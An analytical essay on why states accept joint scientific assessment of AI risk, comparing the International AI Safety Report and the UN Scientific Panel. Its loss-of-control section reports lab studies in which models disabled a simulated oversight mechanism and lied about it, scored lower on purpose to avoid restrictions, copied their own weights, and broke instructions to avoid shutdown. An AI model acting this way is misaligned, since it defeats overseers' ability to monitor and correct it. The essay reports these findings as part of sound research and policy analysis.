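# Joint international scientific assessment of AI risk: why states accept it and whether it changes what they do

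## What scientific assessment and sovereignty cost mean

An international scientific assessment of AI risk is a report in which experts from many countries explain to governments what existing research shows about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Two bodies now do this work. The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, began after the British government's November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Its two full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) has 40 experts, appointed in February 2026, who serve in their personal capacity. Neither body can tell a government or a company what to do.

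Governments accept a body like that much more readily than one with powers. Nearly every state will let an international panel describe what advanced AI systems could do in the wrong hands, but far fewer would let the panel's staff enter a laboratory, read the test records and check the developer's claims. The difference was already visible in 2023, when *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues) mapped the international work then under way. It listed four organisations or groupings that were trying to build consensus on the opportunities and risks (the OECD, a club of mostly wealthy economies; the Global Partnership on AI; the G7; and the International Telecommunication Union), but none that monitored compliance. Why do states accept joint assessment but resist oversight, and does a panel that can only describe ever change what they do?

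### Assessment and its neighbours

A scientific assessment is an organised expert judgement of what existing research shows on a question that governments face. The Safety Report is the example for AI. The experts read and weigh the literature, usually without running new experiments, and state where researchers agree and where they don't. They don't write rules, and they normally undertake to be non-prescriptive, which means describing evidence and options without recommending a policy. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, give two reasons for this restraint: it protects the scientists' credibility, and it keeps them out of quarrels between states.

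Lawyers place scientific assessment in a slightly wider category. *The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) distinguishes eight kinds of authority that states can grant to an international body, one of which is "research and advice". The results are by definition not binding. At most, the body's mandate may entitle its findings to discussion in a designated forum. But advice can include recommendations, which governments may resist even when they aren't binding. In one of the paper's examples, a working group on internet governance, set up by the UN Secretary-General in the early 2000s, recommended that a new council of governments and other interested parties take over the United States' role in overseeing ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses. Just before the report came out, the United States responded by announcing that it wished to keep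 the role, even though the group had no power to take it away. A panel that only assesses evidence, without making recommendations, gives governments less to refuse.

Setting standards differs from assessment: a panel might report that the usual safety tests miss certain dangerous behaviour, while a standard-setter would specify which tests a developer ought to run. In AI, Ho and colleagues pointed to early work by ISO and IEC, whose committees write technical standards for industry. Companies can ignore many such standards, but some other bodies can make binding rules. Members of the World Trade Organization, as Bradley and Kelley note, can adopt a binding interpretation of its agreements by a three-fourths vote, so a state may be bound by an interpretation it voted against.

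Inspecting means checking whether anyone keeps to the rules. International inspection of AI is mainly a proposal. Ho and colleagues sketched an "Advanced AI Governance Organization" that might set standards, audit developers and issue certificates or licences, but they expected adequate monitoring between rival great powers to be very hard to achieve. Such inspection is conceivable in principle, since states have agreed to police-type inspection on their own territory under the Chemical Weapons Convention. However, they had first agreed on a ban and on what counted as breaking it.

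Enforcing means attaching consequences to a breach. These range from peer pressure, to the loss of a vote in the UN General Assembly for members who don't pay their dues, to sanctions by the Security Council. The closest thing to cross-border coercion in AI is probably the export controls that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands used to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. National governments run those controls, rather than an international body.

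A single organisation can do all these jobs, and its remit can grow over time. Separating them still matters, because Bradley and Kelley warn that a theory built on one kind of delegated authority may mislead when applied to another. Much of the research on why states hand over power concerns courts and bureaucracies, which are rather different from a panel of scientists reviewing published research.

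### Sovereignty cost

Sovereignty cost is best taken to mean what a state gives up in control over its own decisions when it joins an international arrangement. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal used the term more broadly in 2000. In a passage quoted in Hathaway's *International Delegation and State Sovereignty* (2007), they include "simple differences in outcome on particular issues", the loss of authority over decisions in a whole field, and deeper encroachments on the state. Hathaway thinks the first of these sets the threshold too low. Read literally, it would make every agreement that works a loss of sovereignty, because all such agreements change some outcome. She prefers to speak of reductions in a state's autonomy. Her objection is decisive for scientific assessment, because a minister who changes course after being convinced by a report has produced a different outcome without giving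 up any control.

By that measure, assessment seems to have almost no sovereignty cost. Hathaway argues that an agreement likely has little or no sovereignty cost if it gives no authority to an international institution. Defenders of "soft law", meaning international arrangements that are vague, non-binding or without a third party to interpret them, make a relative version of this claim. According to *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010), they argue that such arrangements have lower sovereignty costs in sensitive areas, whereas binding commitments can lead to fierce and lengthy bargaining between states.

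However, Bradley and Kelley, writing in the same journal symposium as Hathaway, count it as delegation whenever at least two states empower an international body to decide or do something, even if that body may issue only non-binding proposals or advisory opinions. For them, binding force affects only how much a state delegates. On their definition, a panel that states set up to assess AI risk holds delegated authority, if only a little. Hathaway's "little or no" concerned agreements that involve no delegation, so it cannot simply be applied to a standing panel with a mandate, a membership and a publication schedule. The sovereignty cost of such a panel to a government depends on how much the panel can do without that government's consent, which varies a good deal from one body to another.

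### The IPCC and IPBES

Most experience with joint international scientific assessment comes from two environmental bodies. One is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up in 1988 to assess research on climate change. Its scientists work in groups on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation. Its member governments (195, according to Pouget and colleagues in 2024) approve the summaries of its reports. A full round of assessment usually takes five to seven years.

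The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) followed in 2012 on similar lines. It forms working groups when governments want a topic covered and dissolves them afterwards. Its assessments also draw on a wider range of material, including indigenous and local knowledge and reports from governments and nonprofit organisations.

Climate policy also shows how one government can accept international assessment while rejecting international control. In the decade before Hathaway wrote, American leaders refused to delegate authority to international bodies whose job was to monitor and control greenhouse gas emissions, while American officials and scientists continued to take part in the IPCC. This is only one country and one subject, and such a refusal has many causes besides sovereignty, including the cost of cutting emissions. Still, it suggests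 that governments treat the two kinds of body as different commitments.

### Four steps, and what a government controls at each

An assessment starts with a mandate, which sets what the experts will examine and what they will leave out. In IPBES, member states take part in this scoping stage, which fixes a report's objectives and outline before anyone drafts it. For AI, the choice of scope is already political. Pouget and colleagues argue that a mandate confined to the risks of the most advanced systems would frustrate countries that worry more about missing the technology's benefits, including China, France and many poorer states. A mandate that covered everything might alarm Britain and the United States, which could see it as a way of diluting the discussion of risk. A government that gets a subject excluded at this stage may not need to fight over it later, because a panel can hardly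 embarrass anyone on a subject outside its terms of reference.

The next choice is who writes the assessment. Governments may nominate candidates, elect them, require a spread of regions, or leave the selection to a chair. They also decide whom the experts represent. A delegate takes instructions from a government, while someone who serves in a personal capacity, like the members of the UN Panel, formally does not. The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), an older body, falls in between because its members are scientists but only thirty-one countries have a place on the committee. A state without a place has to rely on other countries' experts, which may be tolerable for radiation doses but less so for a technology it considers vital to its economy.

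Drafting and review count as one step because they alternate, with authors revising their drafts after outsiders comment. Governments can influence this step in two ways. They can comment on drafts, as they do at UNSCEAR, and record a dissent where the body allows it. They can also provide or withhold information, which gives them unusually strong influence in AI. The IPCC relies on peer-reviewed literature, which anyone can read, whereas the companies that build advanced AI hold much of the most current data on it. Pouget and colleagues also observe that important AI research often comes out without peer review because the field moves so fast. The early Safety Report used published sources and had no channel for classified or proprietary material. A government that could obtain such material from its own companies would therefore have some say over how much of it experts elsewhere could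 see, without editing the report.

The last step is approving the text. At the IPCC, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers, a short text for governments at the front of a report, line by line. At UNSCEAR, governments review drafts but do not approve them, and the General Assembly later passes a resolution acknowledging the report. The chair has the final say on the Safety Report. Pouget and colleagues doubt that the UNSCEAR arrangement would suit AI. They think it works partly because radiation science is fairly stable and partly because the committee avoids safety standards and the economic benefits of the technology, and neither condition holds for AI.

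A government can therefore keep some control over an assessment throughout or give it up at almost any stage, and two bodies that both call themselves scientific panels may require very different things of their members. After publication, each government decides for itself what to do with the findings, unless there is a legal trigger, which is a rule in a treaty or national law that attaches consequences to what an assessment body finds. A sentence in a report can then create an obligation, which is reason enough for governments to fight over the text.

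### Two disputes

People disagree about how much sovereignty states give up when they share scientific assessment. Some consider it the easiest function to share, because states keep every decision about rules, money and enforcement. Others argue that it also carries a sovereignty cost, because whoever describes a danger with authority also shapes what voters, courts and other governments will demand. Bradley and Kelley use the term "informal agenda-setting" for something similar, the ability to push an issue forward by drawing attention to it. They exclude it from their definition of delegation because states never deliberately grant it, but they accept that it can follow from powers that states did grant. In that case, governments may give up more influence than they formally agreed to.

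The other dispute is about whether assessment changes what states do. Shaffer and Pollack cite the legal scholar Kal Raustiala's distinction between compliance, which means only that behaviour matches a rule, and effectiveness, which means that the rule caused the behaviour. Compliance is the usual test for international agreements, but it cannot be applied to an assessment, which contains no rule. That leaves the harder causal question of uptake, meaning whether a government used the assessment in making a decision, as distinct from reading it or praising it. Sceptics argue that states follow their interests and will ignore a finding that does not oblige them to act. Others argue that shared assessment can change how governments understand their interests, through argument, learning and repeated contact between officials and scientists.

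The answers to the two disputes depend on each other. If states join these panels because they expect to ignore them, a long list of members is weak evidence of anything. If the panels do change policy, a government has reason to care who sits on them and what they are allowed to write, and low sovereignty cost cannot fully explain why it joined.

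## How the International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel are produced

Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel, but the two work differently. The British government commissioned the Safety Report, other governments nominate advisers to it, and the chair is ultimately responsible for the text. The UN Panel belongs to the General Assembly, which appointed its members, and the members have to agree on a text among themselves.

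### The Safety Report since Bletchley

The governments at the Bletchley summit wanted an evidence base on general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform many different tasks, such as writing text, producing images or programming. An interim report came out in May 2024, just before the follow-up summit in Seoul. The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, in time for the Paris summit. According to Wikipedia, 96 experts worked on the *International AI Safety Report*.

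Two short updates came out between the full editions. The First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report, in October 2025, covered advances in "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, and new evidence that AI systems were hard to monitor and control. The Second Key Update followed in November. The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared on 3 February 2026, ahead of the India AI Impact Summit, and draws on evidence published before December 2025. Publishing just before a summit gives the report an audience of ministers but also a fixed deadline. It is unclear whether a third edition will follow, or which government would host its launch.

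Britain plays a large part in producing the report. The British government commissioned it, according to the Office of the Chair's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. The Crown owns the copyright. The secretariat for the 2026 edition had nine people from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models, and five from Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec.

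Ministers also contributed to the 2026 edition, but only in the forewords. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, wrote one, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, wrote another. Vaishnaw called fair access to computing power and data essential, the kind of policy position that the scientists avoid.

### Writers, reviewers and government nominees

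A team of more than thirty people wrote the 2026 edition. Two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, and three chapter leads worked under Bengio. Most of the team work at universities, research institutes or think tanks, and none lists a leading AI developer as an affiliation. The "over 100 experts" often publicly credited with producing the report include its advisers.

Specialists outside the team read early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to 24 senior advisers, to companies and civil society groups, and to the Expert Advisory Panel, which is made up of government nominees. The senior advisers include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could threaten human survival, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of such warnings. The companies included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the main developers could comment on an assessment of their own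 products. The writers considered all these comments and incorporated them "where appropriate".

The Expert Advisory Panel had nominees from 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. China nominated a member, but the list doesn't include the United States. Some nominees work for public bodies. According to the Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, updated 2026), Australia's representative was Liming Zhu, a research director at Data61, part of the national science agency. The nominees may give only technical feedback, and neither they nor the report endorses any policy. Bengio and colleagues say the writing team had full discretion over the content.

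This leaves governments with little control over the report, but it also frees them from responsibility for it. According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer, or the governments that supported it. A government that dislikes a finding has less reason to contest it because it can point to the disclaimer.

The 2026 report is narrower than the 2025 edition, which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. After consultations, the 2026 team limited itself to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The team explained that researchers know least about these risks and that a narrower report would complement the work of the new UN Panel. This left the broader social questions, which matter a great deal to many poorer states, largely to the UN.

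### How the UN chose its Panel

Governments promised a scientific panel in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, a UN agreement on digital policy. They founded it on 26 August 2025 through the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution required the Secretary-General to hold an open call with published criteria and then recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. More than 2,600 people applied.

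The Secretary-General had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees but could pass them over. The resolution allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation and bars employees of the UN system. It also calls for geographical and gender balance and requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest.

The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members for three years. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists two Americans, two Chinese, a Russian, an Iranian, and members from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Americans and Chinese hold four of the 40 seats, although companies in their countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. The Safety Report does not cap the number of writers from any one country, and it draws most of them from North American and European institutions.

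The members must elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Bengio, who is Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel also covers human rights, culture and the information people receive, on which computer scientists have no special authority, so her election fits its work.

Panel members have the legal status of UN experts on mission, and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. Their formal contact with governments is through the co-chairs, who may brief the General Assembly and hear its views up to twice a year. Each year the Panel also presents a report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies and other interested parties that lasts up to two days. The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

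Governments may also be able to influence what the Panel studies. Its members have said they will take the outcomes of the Dialogue into account and are ready to accept new tasks from member states. The Panel's members can also write thematic briefs on subjects they choose, and they issued a brief in September 2026.

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the Panel's secretariat. Officials from UN agencies served as rapporteurs for the Preliminary Report of July 2026, and United Nations University staff helped draft and edit it. Both groups report to the Panel on questions of substance, which is meant to protect the Panel's independence from the UN. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the Panel within existing resources and encouraged donors to help. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic donor, have done so to date.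 The secretariat acknowledges that the Panel could not have done its work without these donors.

### Working without rules of procedure

The founding resolution contains no rules of procedure. It lets the Panel set up working groups and consult outside experts informally, but it does not set a voting majority, a way to record dissent or a stage at which governments comment on drafts. It also does not define what counts as evidence, beyond "existing research". It is unclear whether the Panel has since adopted formal rules.

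In the Preliminary Report, the members describe the text as a "broad consensus" and expect no member to endorse every point in it. This makes it easier for 40 people from very different disciplines and political systems to publish something together, but readers cannot tell which findings all the members accept and which some of them doubted.

The members also worked fast, releasing the report on 1 July 2026 after first meeting in March. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. Wider consultation with outside experts was to follow publication, whereas the Safety Report's reviewers comment beforehand.

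The haste shows in places in the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. According to the executive summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but according to the main text, roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The difference hardly matters for AI policy, but outside reviewers tend to catch such slips. The United Nations does present the report as preliminary. Its press release announced a first comprehensive report for 2027 (United Nations, 2026), and the report's web page ties the next annual report to the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

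### What the two reports found

Both texts describe capabilities that are improving quickly but unevenly. Bengio and colleagues reported that by the end of 2025, leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions. The systems could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. But they failed at simpler things, such as counting the objects in a picture or recovering from a basic error in a long piece of work. Much of the improvement came from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including giving it more computing power to use before it answers.

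Five months later, the UN Panel reported higher figures. The best models answered around 95% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, up from 36% in 2023. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for such models, the top score had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

Cybersecurity also moved quickly between the two publications. In February Bengio and colleagues cited a competition in which an AI agent, a system that acts on its own towards a goal, found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. They also cited evidence that criminals and state-associated groups were using AI, but could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more. In July the Panel described Anthropic's Mythos model, which had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Scores on a benchmark that tests whether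 agents can reproduce known vulnerabilities had risen from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year.

Neither body restricts itself to peer-reviewed work, which leaves both dependent on developers. Much of the Panel's account of Mythos, for example, relies on Anthropic's own publications. The Panel recognises this dependence, noting that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models and that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

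Bengio and colleagues reported that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It remains hard to assess how much the difficulty of obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work still holds novices back. The Panel likewise says that scientists do not yet understand the extent of this risk. It did not cover the military aspects, which its mandate excludes.

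The evidence on jobs is mixed in both reports. The International AI Safety Report cites research from Denmark and the United States that found no relationship between exposure to AI and overall employment, but also studies that found declines for early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. The UN Panel puts the relative decline at roughly 15% for American workers aged 22 to 25 in such occupations, and contrasts this with Danish data that show effects close to zero. It concludes that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That may be right, but a comparison of two countries is weak evidence for it.

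The Panel gives much more space to who benefits from AI and who does not. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China has 15%. Developers build and test their models for only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The Panel also cites a UN count of 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Another theme is harm to children. In 11 countries of the global South, people have turned images of an estimated 1.2 million children into sexualised deepfakes.

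The Panel's mandate covers opportunities as well as risks, so it also assesses AI's benefits and is fairly careful about the conditions they depend on. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, but the screening worked alongside an existing network of clinics that could provide treatment.

An experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye compared two ways of using AI in mathematics lessons. In practice sessions, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than students without AI, and those with a tutoring system that gave guided hints did 127% better. When the researchers later tested what the students had learned, the ordinary chatbot group underperformed, but the tutoring system reduced this harm.

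According to both reports, progress in managing the risks has not kept up with the technology. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they plan to handle the dangers of more capable models. Most such measures remained voluntary. Bengio and colleagues also warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in real use. They recommend no particular remedy, but report that several imperfect safeguards together protect better than one. The Panel counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to codes of ethics, and found that users rarely measure whether these instruments work.

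Both groups have promised not to prescribe policy, but the Panel keeps to this less strictly. Bengio and colleagues end their discussion of each risk with the difficult choices that policymakers face. The Panel writes that the most urgent shift needed in governance is from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it. It also calls a UN-based platform for dialogue between developers, governments and scientists a "promising option". Both statements are in effect recommendations, and the second concerns the future role of the UN, which set up the Panel.

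Governments should not count agreement between the two reports as two independent findings. Besides Bengio, at least two other scientists, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, took part in both, as members of the Panel and senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. The Panel also cites the Safety Report repeatedly and takes ideas from it, including the "evidence dilemma", the problem that governments may act badly if they act before the evidence is in, and too late if they wait for it.

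### How they express uncertainty and disagreement

Bengio and colleagues distinguish between risks with robust evidence of harm, such as AI-generated media, and those where the evidence comes from laboratory studies, modelling or theory. They also list the gaps in the evidence on each risk and explain what the disputes are about. For instance, they attribute economists' disagreement about jobs partly to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people.

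The International AI Safety Report used two further methods to assess the future of AI itself. One was a set of four scenarios for 2030, taken from the OECD, that range from stalled progress to rapid acceleration. In the first, AI progress levels off, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after climbing quickly between 1930 and 1960. The report treats all four scenarios as plausible and does not choose between them, which is honest but gives governments little help in deciding what to prepare for.

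The other method was to report forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with a good forecasting record. It asked how likely it was that, in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it had in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among skilled general forecasters. Reporting such figures is more informative than writing that "experts disagree", because readers can see how far apart informed people are.

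Another advantage of forecasts is that they can be checked against events. In one forecast, the experts gave a 50% chance that AI would score 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030 on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. By mid-2026 the UN Panel was reporting a best score of 88% on three tiers of that test. The two figures may not refer to exactly the same problems, but the experts seem to have underestimated the pace of progress by several years. That is a reason not to treat expert forecasts as the cautious middle ground, at least in mathematics.

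The Panel uses probabilities less and expresses its doubts mainly in a list, near the end, of areas where it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. These include productivity, jobs, environmental harm and the effects of governance instruments. Its chapter on the economy describes the disagreement more precisely. Conservative estimates of what AI will add to productivity are below 1% over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation output rises roughly tenfold and real wages fall sharply. Disagreement among researchers is harder to find in the rest of the text, even though the Panel describes its job as documenting both consensus and disagreement.

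### Loss of control in the two texts

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. In eight pages on the subject, they identify three necessary conditions. The systems would need sufficient capabilities, such as deceiving people, evading monitoring and copying themselves to other computers. They would also need a tendency to use these capabilities against human wishes, either because someone had told them to or because training had given them goals that nobody intended. Finally, people would have to deploy them where they could do serious damage, for example with access to cloud computing infrastructure rather than as a customer service chatbot.

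The evidence on capabilities comes mostly from laboratories. In one experiment, some models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In other studies, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after receiving information that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. At least one model copied files to a new server after researchers presented them as its own code and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves).

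Outside such settings, the systems could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, and they lost track of their progress on long tasks. Bengio and colleagues conclude that current systems lack the capabilities to pose the risk but are improving in relevant areas.

They also report that experts disagree. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others think that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The authors consider the evidence still insufficient to determine whether and how the behaviour of today's models would scale up to loss of control.

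The UN Panel discusses loss of control in a short passage on AI agents and in scattered remarks elsewhere, but does not define it. It says the risk "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more room to act, and that current methods of oversight are not adequate to manage it, partly because models may recognise when they are being tested and hide what they can do. The Panel also describes a feedback loop. Developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code, some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, and faster progress would make it harder to keep control. In the executive summary, the Panel adds that there are "no scientific guarantees" that agents will follow instructions, and that systems in laboratories have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

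Bengio made a similar point at the launch. In the statement the United Nations published, he said that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This is a strong reason for caution, but it isn't an estimate of how likely such harm is. Scientists may be unable to rule out an event that most of them consider very improbable.

The two accounts are compatible, since a risk can grow from a low level. However, the Panel omits two points that the Safety Report makes prominently: the systems examined could not yet cause loss of control, and experts disagree about whether later ones could. The Panel also does not list loss of control among its evidence gaps. A minister who read only the UN text would therefore see a firmer warning without learning how much experts dispute it.

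The Panel's breadth and its three-month schedule probably explain the difference better than newer evidence does. The Panel could draw on research from the first half of 2026, which might explain some of the difference, but it cites a 2024 survey by Peter Park and colleagues for the claim that models lie and cheat to avoid being shut down. Bengio led both efforts, so a change of leadership is unlikely to be the cause.

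### The two bodies side by side

| | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| **Mandate** | Request from governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit; British commission | General Assembly resolution of August 2025 |
| **Scope** | Since 2026, emerging risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage them | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain |
| **Authors** | More than 30 writers under a chair with ultimate responsibility | 40 experts in a personal capacity, with three-year terms and two co-chairs |
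| **Role of governments** | Nominate advisers, who give technical feedback only; Britain supplies much of the secretariat | May nominate candidates; appoint the members through the General Assembly; hear from the co-chairs up to twice a year |
| **Evidence admitted** | Published research, including company publications; December 2025 cut-off for the second edition | Existing research; the Preliminary Report also cites company publications, news reports and court cases |
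| **Frequency** | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, with two key updates in between | One report a year, plus thematic briefs when the Panel sees a need |
| **Product** | A long assessment without specific policy recommendations | A "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report for the Global Dialogue |

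## The view that assessment is the easiest function for states to share

If the loss of sovereignty depends on what an international body can do without a government's consent, states should accept a panel of scientists more readily than a regulator or inspectors. Several proposals for governing AI internationally rest on that expectation. Ho and colleagues thought a scientific commission worthwhile in most circumstances, but expected agreement on monitoring to become harder the more intrusive it was. The least intrusive form they describe is self-reporting, as under the Paris climate agreement. The International Civil Aviation Organization and similar bodies go further and check whether governments have adopted the recommended rules. The most intrusive form would be inspecting large data centres, which some states might refuse because inspectors could pass their secrets to an adversary.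 A commission that reviews published research does not need access to data centres.

Pouget and colleagues add that shared science was a precondition for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, though not a guarantee of cooperation. On the United Nations website, Secretary-General António Guterres presents the UN Panel as the source of independent scientific insight that the world has lacked. None of them claims that assessment is enough. Their combined case is that governments can agree on assessment now, while they still disagree about most of what might follow.

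### Proposals for an "IPCC for AI"

Such a body is usually called an "IPCC for AI", but the proposals differ in how closely they follow the IPCC. Ho and colleagues drew on the IPCC, IPBES and the panel that assesses ozone depletion under the Montreal Protocol. They noted that 234 scientists from 66 states had drawn on 14,000 papers for the IPCC's most recent assessment at the time, whereas little research existed on the risks of advanced AI. An AI commission might therefore have to organise conferences and publish research agendas before it had much to assess. Ho and colleagues also doubted that a commission with broad political representation could reach a scientific consensus, and thought that smaller, less formal advisory panels might keep up with the technology better.

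Pouget and colleagues wanted to divide the work between two reports. The UN would produce a broad report every few years, with governments closely involved, as they are at the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a separate annual report on the risks of the most advanced systems. Its possible hosts were the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD, and the International Science Council, a non-governmental body. They reasoned that governments are more likely to accept findings they helped produce, but that government involvement slows the work and makes it less independent.

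Researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative tried to combine the two in one organisation. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed a council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly, alongside a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government. The experts would draft an annual report. Any council member could add a footnote of dissent, and two-thirds of the council could change the wording. The researchers argued that this indirect influence would make countries more likely to consider the work politically relevant.

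Governments chose none of these designs. No state can amend the UN Panel's text or add a footnote to it, so states evidently did not need editing rights to accept a panel. This suggests that other features made the Panel acceptable. It does not refute the Oxford or Carnegie proposals, which were more concerned with whether governments would use the findings. Whether governments should approve the text is a separate dispute.

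### What a government risks by agreeing

The most obvious attraction of joint assessment is that its findings don't oblige anyone to act. The *EU Statement* (2026), which the EU delegation delivered when the Panel's co-chairs met the General Assembly on 19 June, stressed that the Panel would not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. Switzerland and India made similar points at the meeting, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Bengio agreed, and told the delegates that the Panel makes no recommendations because it would otherwise become politicised very quickly.

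However, many governments at the same meeting wanted recommendations. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (the G77, a bloc of 134 mostly developing countries), asked whether the report would contain concrete and actionable ones. China hoped for practical advice on AI development, and Kenya and the Philippines also looked forward to recommendations. They mostly had in mind finance, technology transfer and access to computing power, which richer states and companies would have to provide. Governments can easily welcome advice that others would have to follow, so the absence of obligation probably matters more to those that expect the advice to concern them.

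A state can also ignore an assessment, or stop taking part, with few consequences. The UN Panel has no member states, so none can withdraw. No government has to pay a fee, submit data or respond to the report. The Safety Report requires almost as little of governments. Ireland's adviser found the tone of the 2024 interim version excessively negative and recorded the objection in a brief published dissent. The United States had no nominee on the advisory panel for the 2026 edition, but American officials can still read the report.

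That last point gives assessment an advantage over most other things states might share. A report is what economists call a non-rival good, because one government's use of it leaves no less for the others. Ho and colleagues also considered a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a partnership to develop advanced systems and distribute them to countries that lack them. Its members would have to agree on who gets access, who pays, and how to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading along with the useful ones, whereas states can publish a literature review without settling these questions.

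The Panel's time is limited, though, and governments compete for it. In June the EU suggested nine subjects for thematic briefs, from cybersecurity to education. The United Arab Emirates asked about water, energy and people with disabilities, and Nepal wanted AI's environmental footprint to become a core priority. The Panel's forty members have other jobs and cannot cover all of this well. Deciding what goes into the report therefore involves some of the same bargaining as other kinds of cooperation, even though the finished report is easy to share.

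### What a government gains

For a country without advanced AI developers, an international assessment offers knowledge it could hardly produce alone. Uganda's delegate said in June that developing countries lack the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced systems. Morocco's delegate observed that governments had so far learned about AI from the companies that make it. The G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), from February, called for impartial scientific guidance to help developing countries design their own policies and gain "technological autonomy", and also insisted on national sovereignty.

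These governments evidently see no conflict between the two demands, and they have a good argument. A ministry that can consult independent experts has more control over whether to buy a product than one that must take the vendor's word for what it can do. For a state that would otherwise rely on vendors, joint assessment may therefore increase its sovereignty. Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Arab Group, likewise asserted every state's sovereign right to set its own AI policy and welcomed the Panel in the same speech.

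The gain has limits. A general report cannot tell a health ministry whether a particular diagnostic tool will work in its hospitals, and Uganda will still lack the means to test one. Countries that already have their own expert institutions gain less. Britain, which has the AI Security Institute, welcomed the Panel but asked how it would avoid duplicating the Safety Report. Such a country stands to benefit mainly from other governments being better informed, which helps if it wants them to act against risks that cross borders. Ho and colleagues point out that a country can suffer from dangerous AI capabilities developed in another jurisdiction.

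Governments may also take part to influence the work or to be seen to act. They had no draft to edit in June, but they could tell the co-chairs what they wanted. India asked the Panel to give AI's benefits in developing countries as much attention as its risks, and to adhere strictly to the mandate. Russia wanted the Panel to focus on the interests of what it called the global majority and to stay out of military matters. France encouraged the Panel not to be afraid of sounding the alarm.

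The states' interest in prestige was just as visible. Poland and the United Arab Emirates expressed pride in their nationals on the Panel, and Brazil was pleased with the appointment of a Brazilian professor. India recalled its own AI summit, France recalled its 2025 summit, and Costa Rica noted that it had led the negotiations on the founding resolution with Spain. Joint assessment lets a government get credit for doing something about AI with little effort and without regulating any company.

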